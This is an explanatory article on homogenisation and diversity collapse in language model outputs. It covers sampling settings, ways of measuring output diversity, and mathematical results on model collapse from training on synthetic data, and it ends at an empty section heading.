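# Homogenisation and diversity collapse in AI outputs, and how safety frameworks might measure them

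## What homogenisation and collapse mean

In AI research, homogenisation is a fall in the variety of what AI models produce, or of what people produce with their help. Most of the research concerns large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It deals mainly with open-ended prompts, which have many good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave this prompt to 25 models, 50 times each, in *Artificial Hivemind*, and the largest group of replies called time a river.

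Researchers use "collapse" for several different stronger forms of narrowing. In mode collapse, one model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers, whatever the cause. In model collapse, successive models degrade as they learn from the outputs of earlier ones, losing rare content first. In knowledge collapse, the range of information people encounter shrinks, which some researchers attribute to reliance on AI answers. A model can show mode collapse without any AI-written text in its training data, so mode collapse is not evidence of model collapse.

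### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. This random draw is called sampling, and it is the main reason the same prompt can give different answers.

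Temperature is a number, T, that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take an invented case in which the text so far is "Time is a" and only three tokens are possible: "river" at 80%, "thief" at 15% and "weaver" at 5%, all at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 gives the river about 96%, the thief 3% and the weaver less than 1%. Raising it to 2 gives them roughly 59%, 26% and 15%. At 0 the software simply takes the top-scoring token every time.

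According to an explainer from the University of New Mexico, temperature controls how broadly a model samples from what it has already learned, and less expected tokens are not inherently more creative. In the invented case, the river remains the most likely comparison at every temperature, and no fourth comparison is added. High temperatures also tend to make text incoherent, as Jiang and colleagues note. Developers' documentation nevertheless often presents temperature as a way to control creativity. *Temperature*, a guide from the French AI company Mistral, associates low values with accuracy and high values with diverse and creative responses.

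Another common setting, top-p, cuts off unlikely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the value used in the *Artificial Hivemind* experiment, the software keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. The river and the thief together reach 95%, so the weaver could never appear. Some of the narrowness in a sample can therefore come from the sampler rather than the model.

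Even at a temperature of 0, the same prompt can get different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. The tiny numerical difference that results can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the texts diverge from there. This variation reflects server load, not a wider range of ideas in the model.

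Users are now losing the ability to set temperature. Google ignores temperature and top-p on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and its future models will return an error to anyone who sets them. Anthropic rejects non-default values on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and according to its *Release notes* (2026), the same settings can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October. Anyone who tests such models for variety has to accept the developer's sampling settings but can still change the prompt.

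### How developers make an assistant

Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict the next token in a large body of text, much of it from the web. A base model continues the text it is given, so after "Write a metaphor about time" it might produce either a metaphor or more classroom exercises.

Post-training turns this into an assistant. The developer typically trains the model on example conversations, then has it write several answers to each prompt and scores them. The scores come from people or from a reward model, a separate model that predicts human ratings. Further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. If raters like rivers slightly more than thieves, this step could make the model choose rivers almost every time. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models tracked human ratings less well among answers that people rated about equally. In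 those cases, a reward model might favour one good answer over another without good reason.

Synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI model produced, can enter at either stage. It enters the base model's training when developers collect web pages that people wrote with an assistant, which are usually unlabelled. Developers add it deliberately in post-training when they have an existing model write example conversations or grade answers. If several companies use the same model for this, their assistants may inherit the same habits. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines and synthetic data contamination as possible reasons why different models answer alike, but say the causes remain unclear because companies keep their training details private.

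### Four kinds of narrowing

People use "homogenisation" for at least four things, and the metaphor about time helps to separate them.

The simplest form is repetition within one model. For example, someone could ask one assistant fifty times for a metaphor for the same thing and get a river nearly every time. An ordinary user would hardly notice, because most people ask once and a river is a good metaphor. The repetition is only visible when someone compares many answers.

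Convergence between models means that assistants from different companies keep offering the river too. Jiang's team plotted their 1,250 answers on a plane and saw two groups, a large one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute that description. They collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, sculptors in 18.4%, pickpockets in 16.4% and weavers in 13.6%, followed by a long tail of rarer comparisons. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers, mostly from five of the models, offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that used only one metaphor, the river's share was 85.1%. They also labelled 2,150 answers from 43 models that Jiang's team had shared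 with them, and there the river reached 90.2% and weaving only 3.3%. The answers are therefore heavily concentrated, but around one dominant idea with a tail of others rather than in two clusters. This matters in practice because a better prompt might bring out more of the alternatives that already appear under a plain one.

Losing rare content over generations of training requires a sequence of models. For example, a developer trains a second model on metaphors that the first one wrote, then a third on metaphors from the second. A glacier appeared 22 times in the 750 answers, so a random sample of fifty answers would miss it more than one time in five. A model that learned its time metaphors only from a sample without it could not pass the glacier on to the next model.

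Convergence among people who use AI means that their own work becomes more alike. For example, if a thousand students ask an assistant for help with a poem about time, most of their poems might include a river. Each poem may still be better than the one the student would have written alone, so researchers who grade pieces one by one can easily miss the convergence.

Each of these can occur without the others. If one company's assistant always offers the river metaphor and a rival's always offers the thief, both repeat themselves without converging. If every assistant draws evenly on the same hundred metaphors, none of them repeats itself much, yet someone who consults five of them gets almost no more variety than from asking one of them five times. Pooled figures can hide such differences between models. The river's share would be 80% if twelve models always chose it and three never did,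 but also if fifteen models each chose it four times in five. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether every model uses the same set of less common metaphors.

Repetition and convergence can both occur without synthetic data. Human ratings could cause repetition, and training on the same human web text could cause convergence. Generational loss can remove rare answers, such as the glacier, while leaving the common ones as varied as before. It could also make two separate lines of models less alike if they lose different rare items. People who use a varied assistant can still converge if an app shows them all the same few suggestions, and people who use a repetitive one can stay varied if they use it only to fix their spelling.

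These kinds of homogenisation can still contribute to one another. A repetitive assistant puts the same imagery into many users' drafts, the users publish them, and the next round of web collection for training data includes them. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that reducing repetition within models may also reduce convergence between them, though their experiments cover only repetition within models.

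### When sameness is wanted

Jain and colleagues argue that the task determines whether homogenisation is a problem and what counts as variety. Identical answers to a sum, for example, are not a problem. Their test is functional diversity, which means whether a user would see two responses to a given prompt as meaningfully different. They sort prompts into eight types.

| Type of task | Example | What counts as a different answer |
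|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing; answers should agree |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die | Another option |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method, same result |
| Open problem or design | Design a room for comfort and low energy use | Another strategy |
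| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Other creative elements, such as plot or tone |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Another view |

A single measure of diversity is not enough, because answers can differ in method even when they should agree on the result. If a model is asked repeatedly how many divisors 196 has, every answer should be nine, but one might list the divisors while another factorises 196 into 2² × 7², adds one to each exponent and multiplies the results. If diversity is measured by counting different words, a wrong answer can raise the score as easily as a new method.

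Jain and colleagues checked the scheme against human judgement by asking 22 annotators to mark 105 pairs of responses as "same" or "different". Half of the annotators used a task-specific definition of difference and half used a general one, and the majority verdicts of the two groups correlated at 0.90. Verdicts from language models given the task-specific definitions also correlated with the human majority at 0.90 or above. Embedding similarity, which turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are, correlated at about 0.8. The study was small and left out the mathematics problems because the annotators lacked the training to judge them. The annotators also agreed least on creative writing, where most of the worry about homogenisation lies.

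Attempts to make models' responses more varied can introduce errors when they ignore the task. On questions with one correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests for different responses produced about two distinct answers in every five attempts, so at least one had to be wrong. When the instructions specified the right kind of variety for the task, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet kept to a single answer on those questions. On creative prompts, the same approach used instructions to change the tone, genre or point of view, and the models moved away from their default responses.

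The scheme does not settle how much variety is enough. Fifty metaphors about time should not all be rivers, but nobody has shown how many of fifty people would choose a river. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, going back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so a model that favours it could be collapsing or faithfully copying human habit.

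### The harms alleged

The most common concern is that ideas and minority views disappear. Jiang and colleagues warn of less creativity and a gradual homogenisation of human thought, and note that 15.2% of the 26,070 open-ended requests in their collection of real user queries asked for brainstorming. Minority views are at risk even when each answer is defensible. If a community splits 70 to 30 on a question and an assistant always gives the majority's answer, the minority's view never appears in its output. The argument depends on model output being less varied than the human writing it replaces, and *Artificial Hivemind* did not collect human answers for comparison. Schaeffer's team ran a small pilot to gather some, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models and did not use them.

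Shared mistakes are a separate concern, which more varied writing would not fix. If many employers screen applications with the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejects can be rejected by all of them. A company that uses one model to check another gets little protection if both make the same errors. The last concern is future training data. If repetitive AI text makes up a growing share of what developers collect, later models may learn from less varied data than earlier ones did, and rare facts, dialects and styles would probably disappear first.

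Jiang and colleagues class the effects of homogeneity as long-term AI safety risks, which raises the question of whether AI developers' safety policies address them. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and responding to severe risks from its most capable models. It typically sets thresholds, such as a level of ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and states what the developer will do when a model reaches one.

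## How the diversity of outputs is measured

A developer must be able to measure diversity to set a threshold for it. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures, which compare words, ideas or embeddings, and the same answers can count as diverse on one measure but not on another. To illustrate these measures, suppose a model answers "Write a metaphor about time" ten times, and eight answers describe time as a river, one as a thief and one as a weaver.

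### Comparing words

The simplest measures look for repeated wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, describe a standard score built on it:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

"Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six two-word n-grams between them. Four of these are distinct ("time is", "is a", "a river" and "a thief"), so distinct-2 is 4/6, or 0.67.

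Self-BLEU relies on BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. Here the references are the other answers in the sample:

self-BLEU = (1/N) × Σᵢ BLEU(answer i, all the other answers)

A high value means the answers reuse each other's phrases. According to *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021), the computing time grows with the square of the number of answers, which rules the measure out for large collections.

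Compression is much faster. A program such as gzip stores a repeated string once and then points back to it, so repetitive text shrinks more:

compression ratio = original size / compressed size

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports that this ratio carries much the same information as most of the slower n-gram scores. Self-BLEU correlates only weakly with it, so the paper recommends reporting both. A higher ratio means more repetition under this definition, but *SPA* (2026), a paper on teaching models new facts, treats a lower ratio as a sign of redundancy. Anyone comparing two papers has to check whether a higher ratio means more or less repetition in each.

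All these measures miss paraphrase. "Time is a river" and "The hours slip past us toward the sea" share almost no words, so eight rewordings of the same metaphor could be counted as eight ideas. The measures also treat "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" as near-copies, although the ideas differ.

### Counting ideas

The alternative is to group the answers by idea and count the groups. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) does this for answers to 1,100 prompts, 1,000 of them from real conversations with ChatGPT. It treats two answers as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, a rule that resembles Jain and colleagues' functional diversity. A story retold with new character names therefore counts as the same story.

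The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small language model as a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does. The score, distinct_k, is the number of groups among k answers, so the invented sample has a distinct_10 of 3. On the remaining 100 pairs, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79% of the time according to the paper's main text and 71% according to its appendix, and both rates are low enough that small differences in score between models mean little.

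Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models that are now old. GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct answers in ten on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76, while the tiny Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.74. Many of the extra answers were poor, though, which is why the benchmark has a second score that includes quality:

utility_k = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ × newᵢ × uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i, rated from 1 to 10, newᵢ is 1 if answer i starts a new group and 0 otherwise, and p is the chance that the user asks for another answer, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. Suppose every answer in the invented sample has a quality of 8. If the river, the thief and the weaver come first, second and third, the utility is 4.4. If the river still comes first but the thief and the weaver come ninth and tenth, the utility is 2.3, because few users would get that far. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.81 on utility, below GPT-4o's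 3.27.

A count ignores how common each idea is. Eight rivers, one thief and one weaver make three ideas, but so do four rivers, three thieves and three weavers. Shannon entropy takes the shares into account. If idea i has the share pᵢ,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

effective number = exp(H)

In the invented sample the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The river contributes 0.8 × 0.223 = 0.18 to the entropy, and the thief and the weaver contribute 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.23 each, so the total is 0.64. The exponential of 0.64 is about 1.9, so the sample is as varied as one with 1.9 equally common ideas. The more even sample has an effective number of about 3.0.

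Ecologists have long counted species this way, and *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) applies the formula to the claims that models make about a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues applied it to real metaphors about time and got 1.86 for the answers that committed to a single metaphor. They point out that a number near two could mean two equally common ideas or one dominant idea with a few rare ones, so the top idea's share should be reported with it. The result also depends on how the answers are labelled, since counting a calm river and a flood as separate ideas gives a higher number than treating them as one.

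### Comparing embeddings

Embeddings avoid the need for labels. The usual measure is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of answers, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Its complement is Rao's quadratic entropy, the average distance between two answers drawn at random:

Q = (1/N²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ))

where xᵢ is the embedding of answer i. The sum includes each answer paired with itself, so the mean similarity between different answers is 1 − Q × N/(N − 1). Schaeffer's team measured an average Q of 0.191 among 50 answers from one model, which corresponds to a mean similarity of 0.805.

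Suppose that in the invented sample, two answers with the same metaphor have a similarity of 1 and two with different metaphors have a similarity of 0.7. The value of 0.7 is realistic, since Schaeffer and colleagues found medians of 0.70 to 0.72 for answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. This is one reason they dispute 0.8 as a cut-off for convergence. Two randomly drawn answers use different metaphors 34% of the time, so Q is 0.34 × 0.3, or about 0.10. Ten rewordings of the river metaphor with a similarity of 0.89 to one another would also give 0.10, so the mean cannot distinguish a dominant idea with rare alternatives from one idea in ten phrasings.

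Q also flattens as diversity grows. With two, four and eight equally common and completely different answers, it is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score to double each time instead. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all pairs of answers, with 1 on the diagonal. Dividing the table by N gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, λᵢ, add up to 1 and show roughly how the sample divides among independent directions of variation. The score treats these eigenvalues like shares:

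Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score is 1 if all the answers are identical and N if they are all completely different. If different metaphors have a similarity of 0, the eigenvalues of the invented sample are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score is 1.9, as before. If their similarity is 0.7, the eigenvalues are about 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03, and the score falls to 1.4. The Vendi score is an effective number that needs no labels, but it depends heavily on the similarity function. It also ignores quality, so Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure of quality.

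In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such measures on collections whose diversity they controlled by varying the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread across them, and how far apart the topics were. They scored each measure on how well it ranked the collections by diversity, with 1 for a perfect ranking. On Wikipedia sentences, graph entropy, which links the embeddings into a network, scored highest with an average of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three kinds of variation, and Su and colleagues advise against it. However, they tested single sentences, so their ranking of the measures may not hold for a chatbot's long answers.

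### Within one model, between models and pooled

Scoring each level separately can reveal differences that a pooled score misses. Suppose that in one pair of models, one always answers with a river metaphor and the other always with a thief metaphor. In a second pair, each model uses each metaphor half the time. Both pairs produce a pool of half rivers and half thieves, so their pooled scores are the same. If different metaphors have a similarity of 0, the scores at each level are as follows.

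| | Each model repeats its own answer | Each model splits evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Rao's Q within a model | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rao's Q between models | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rao's Q of the pool | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effective number within a model | 1 | 2 |
| Effective number between models | 2 | 1 |
| Effective number of the pool | 2 | 2 |

For Rao's Q, the within-model and between-model parts add up to the pooled figure, provided each model contributes equally many answers. Effective numbers multiply.

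Real models lie between these extremes. For 15 models and 12 metaphor topics, Schaeffer's team measured an average Q of 0.191 within models and 0.341 when the models' answers were pooled. The difference of 0.150 comes from variation between models. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) covers 23 open-weight models (models anyone can download) in 13 languages. Repeated answers from one model had a mean similarity of 0.857, and answers from different models 0.750, so switching models added more variety than asking the same model again. None of these figures measures whether two models make the same mistakes, because that requires questions with known answers.

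### Same meaning, different form

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, scored the same answers on 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. They used 18 models and 279 open-ended English prompts, with at least 30 answers per model to each prompt. To compare the measures, they put them on a common scale:

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

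D_within is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same prompt, and D_between is the average distance when the two answers come from different models. D_random is the distance between answers drawn at random from all prompts and models. N is 1 if different models' answers to a prompt are as close together as answers from a single model, and 0 if they are as far apart as randomly drawn answers.

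| What the measure compares | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Embeddings of the best-matching sentences | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Whether the answer has headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Whether it ends with a stock phrase | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

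Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. Part of this contrast comes from their scale, N, which measures distances relative to those between random pairs of answers. Random pairs mostly answer different prompts, so their embeddings are far apart, and any two answers to the same prompt look close by comparison. But an ending such as "I hope this helps" depends more on the model than on the prompt, so random pairs differ on it about as much as pairs from two models do. The researchers treat N only as a ranking and report the raw distances beside it.

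Their test with people gives more direct evidence against relying on embeddings. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, compared with 0.61 for the sentence-matching measure. Its correlation with the ratings of form was 0.14 and not statistically significant. In one pair explaining what a linear graph is, one answer defined it correctly and the other gave a definition that its own example contradicted. The embedding similarity was 0.85, but the annotators rated the pair's similarity 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

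The choice of measure can change the direction of the trend. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from 2024 and 2026 in five families of open-weight models. The distance between models fell by 10.0% when measured with whole-answer embeddings but rose by 9.6% when measured by matching sentences. On most of the measures that changed significantly, each model's own answers became more alike (17 of 22 measures), while different models' answers became less alike (14 of 21). The families contain fairly small models whose sizes changed between releases, and the larger study included only lightweight versions of Gemini and GPT, so the flagship assistants may behave differently.

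### Choices that move a score

Measured diversity depends heavily on the prompt, including its topic and wording. In the data from Schaeffer's team, the mean similarity among one model's metaphors was 0.854 for time and 0.741 for food. When the researchers told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective number of directions in which the pooled embeddings varied rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A developer could therefore report a large gain in embedding diversity without showing that users get more ideas.

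Studies use different sampling settings, which makes their results hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which they considered the best case for diversity, while Qiu's and Davey's teams added a top-p cut-off of 0.9. Incoherent text can also raise embedding-based diversity scores, as happened in Davey's study when the smallest models broke down in some languages, including Japanese and Basque.

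The number of answers affects both counts and ratios. Ten answers may cover a repetitive model's full range but only a small part of a varied model's, so equal samples make the varied model look less varied than it is. *What and Whose Knowledge?* corrects for this by estimating how much of each model's range a sample covers, then trimming the samples to equal coverage. Distinct-n falls as a pool of answers grows, because common phrases recur. Davey's team had 50 answers from each model but only about three from people, so they averaged over pairs of answers instead.

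Longer texts repeat more words. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, news articles averaging 452 words had a compression ratio of 2.62, while human-written summaries averaging 52 words had a ratio of 2.28. By that measure, the articles look more repetitive, even though people wrote both. A common remedy is to cut all texts to the same length, as *SPA* does at 100 words. Davey's team compared word fragments in answers from models, averaging 2,337 characters, and from people, averaging 585. Cutting every answer to 500 characters reduced the gap in similarity only from 0.141 to 0.138, so length did not explain the gap.

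The results also depend on the embedding model. Davey and colleagues found that people's answers had a mean similarity of 0.657 with one embedding model and 0.727 with another, and the gap between language models and people shrank from 0.200 to 0.143. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares an embedding measure with category-based measures on the same ideas from GPT-4o and from people. Relative to the spread of the scores, the gap between GPT-4o and people was 2.4 to 3.3 times as large with the embedding measure. The paper does not say which measure gives the true gap.

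With so many measures available, a researcher could pick the one that gives the desired result. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) deals with this by fixing a set of measures in advance, and a developer that tied a threshold to a score would have to do the same. Average scores are more reliable than scores for single outputs. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) scored novelty with a language model as judge and with embeddings. The two scores correlated at 0.91 when averaged for each of 60 combinations of model, dataset and method, but agreed less on individual outputs.

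### What to compare a score with

Diversity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) points out that scores for model outputs alone cannot show whether shared use of a model adds to the existing overlap between people's ideas.

People are the natural baseline when the worry is that AI will replace human writing. For the prompts in Davey's study, answers from different people had a mean similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.857 for repeated answers from one model. Comparing one model with many people makes sense if many people consult the same assistant instead of one another. When Davey's team compared different models with different people, the gap shrank to 0.093, and in Basque it reversed. Good human data is also scarce. The human baseline in *NoveltyBench* is eight of its authors, all from one institution, whose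 answers probably vary less than the public's. Their answers were still more varied than those of most of the models.

For factual questions, a web search may be a better comparison, since it shows what a user might have found without the assistant. But search engines favour popular pages, and some of those pages now contain AI text. Outputs can also be compared with a list of valid answers. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked repeatedly to write about a famous physicist named only about 6% of the physicists on the corresponding Wikipedia page, most often Einstein. Such a list shows the range of possible answers, but a group of people might also cover little of it.

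Comparing a new release with an earlier model shows whether outputs have narrowed, but not whether the earlier model's outputs were already too narrow. Developers also withdraw old models, so anyone planning such comparisons should keep the old answers. Two of the 15 models that Schaeffer's team had used were no longer available when the team ran a follow-up test. Comparing an assistant with its own base model shows what post-training changed, but a base model may need sample answers in the prompt before it responds to a question. Qiu and colleagues gave their base models three sample answers and the assistants none, so they treated the base models' results as a reference point rather than a direct comparison.

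## Mathematical models of training on AI-generated data

Model collapse happens over a sequence of models, whereas a diversity score describes one model at one moment. Training a large commercial model dozens of times to observe collapse would cost too much, so researchers study the process in mathematical models simple enough to solve exactly. The simplest of these fits a distribution to n samples, draws n new samples from the fitted distribution, and repeats the process on the new samples.

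### How resampling loses variety

Suppose the n samples are numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ². The standard way to fit a distribution is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed samples most probable. For a Gaussian, this gives the fitted curve the same mean and variance as the samples.

The variance of a set of numbers is half the average squared difference between two of them picked at random. With n samples, both picks land on the same sample one time in n, and the difference is then zero. Otherwise the picks are two independent draws from the original curve, and half their squared difference averages σ². The expected variance of the fitted curve is therefore σ²(1 − 1/n). Every later generation loses the same fraction, so after t generations

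expected variance = σ² × (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations. With 10,000 samples, the same loss takes 10,000 generations.

Statisticians often correct for this shrinkage by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when they compute the variance. This keeps the expected variance at σ² in every generation, but *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. If that factor were equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, one generation of each would leave only 0.75 of the original variance. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with a very large variance keep the average up. With 100 samples per generation, a typical run has only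 about 36% of its original variance after 100 generations, even with the correction.

The same loop can lose whole categories. Suppose 1% of the original texts are in a rare dialect. The probability that a sample of 100 texts contains none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If that happens, the next model gives the dialect a probability of zero, and it cannot return without fresh data. Shumailov and colleagues point out that the process only stops when a single category is left, and that each category's chance of being the last one equals its original share. The expected chance that two random texts belong to different categories is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation, for the same reason as the variance. That chance is Rao's Q when all categories count as completely different. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves that a simple statistical language model always collapses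 if it learns only from synthetic data.

How fast a category disappears depends on how often it occurred in the original data. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that its chance of surviving k generations is at least 1 − exp(−c/k), where c is the original count. A word that occurred 1,000 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 1,000 generations, while a word that occurred ten times has that guarantee for only ten. The paper concludes that models would forget frequent words slowly. A fact that appears only three times has a weak guarantee, however large the dataset is.

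Increasing the sample size from one generation to the next also slows the loss. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the model's parameters as a random walk whose steps are smaller when the samples are larger, and finds that increasing the sample size fast enough prevents collapse. In the Gaussian example, starting with 100 samples and doubling every generation would preserve about 98% of the expected variance forever. The paper also finds that the sample size must grow faster for biased estimators, whose errors don't average out to zero.

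### Three sources of error

These examples isolate sampling error, the first of three errors that Shumailov and colleagues distinguish, which they call statistical approximation error. It arises because a finite sample can miss parts of the distribution it is drawn from, and it shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

A limited model class causes functional expressivity error. For example, a single Gaussian cannot represent data with two separate peaks. Functional approximation error comes from imperfect fitting due to aspects of the training procedure, such as the choice of objective. More data does not remove either error.

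The errors can compound over generations. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare content "early collapse". In "late collapse", the model's distribution looks little like the original and often has much less variance. A more flexible model can reduce the error from a limited model class, but it can also fit the noise in a sample and pass that noise on to the next generation.

A top-p cut-off adds another bias, because the tokens it excludes would be missing from the resulting training text even if the sample were infinite.

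### Replacing or keeping the old data

In the loop above, each generation discards all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if developers keep it. The paper uses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d input numbers. Each original label is the sum given by the true weights, plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T real examples. It then relabels the same inputs, with new noise added, and the next model learns from those labels.

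Under replacement, each model learns only from the newest labels. Gerstgrasser and colleagues take the result for this case from earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob's group. The expected squared error after t generations is

error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × t

Under accumulation, each model learns from the original labels and all the synthetic ones so far:

error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

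The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because batch number i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore moves the estimated weights by 1/i as much as it would alone, and squaring this gives 1/i².

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered an intermediate case, in which each generation discards the old data but trains on a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one would be. The error then grows with the logarithm of t. The table gives the errors for d = 10, T = 111 and σ² = 1, where the first model's error is 0.1. The last row gives the error for a model trained on the same total amount of real data.

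| Training data for each generation | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic batch only | 1.0 | 10 |
| Newest synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Original data and all synthetic batches | 0.155 | 0.163 |
| Real data only, in growing amounts | 0.009 | 0.0009 |

Accumulation keeps the error bounded, but no later model is better than the first. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, found the same factor of π²/6 when estimating the mean of almost any distribution. They note that without new real data, an estimate that ignores all the synthetic batches is more accurate than one that weights every batch equally.

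The regression theorem assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that there are at least two more examples than weights. It also assumes that every generation reuses the same real inputs, so only the labels are synthetic. However, a language model that writes whole documents also generates the inputs for its successors, and it could stop covering some topics.

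### When more data stops helping

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word in their theory for error that grows without limit. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses it for cases where larger training sets no longer improve the model, and concludes that this can happen even if only 1% of the data is synthetic.

Their basic model is also a linear regression, but with a single round of training. A share s of the examples comes from a synthetic source whose weights differ from the true ones by a fixed amount δ. With plenty of data, the fitted weights approach a blend of the two sources and are therefore wrong by s × δ. The squared error cannot fall below roughly

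error floor = s² × (size of δ)²

More data from the same mixture does not lower this floor. Giving the synthetic examples less weight does, but the floor disappears only if their effective share goes to zero. The floor can be very low. At a synthetic share of 10%, it is one hundredth of the error from training on synthetic data alone, and at 1% it is one ten-thousandth. The 1% result therefore shows that a limit exists, but it does not show that a small amount of synthetic data ruins a model.

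Dohmatob and colleagues also studied a simplified neural network. Larger models generally degraded more when the synthetic data differed substantially from the real data. This trend could reverse once the model had more parameters than training examples, but increasing its size still did not eliminate the degradation.

In *A Tale of Tails* (2024), which Gerstgrasser and colleagues summarise, Dohmatob's group separately analysed how losing rare content affects scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model's error falls as its training data grows. Suppose a model can answer a question only if the relevant fact appeared in its training data. More data brings in rarer facts, so the error keeps falling. If a generator never produces facts below a certain frequency, a new model trained on its output can learn only the facts above that cut-off, and its error stops falling once it has learned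 them. No amount of such synthetic data restores the original scaling law, though enough real data does. For this reason, the tool for detecting synthetic training data presented in *SynthSentry* (2026) looks for changes in rare content.

### When accumulation fails

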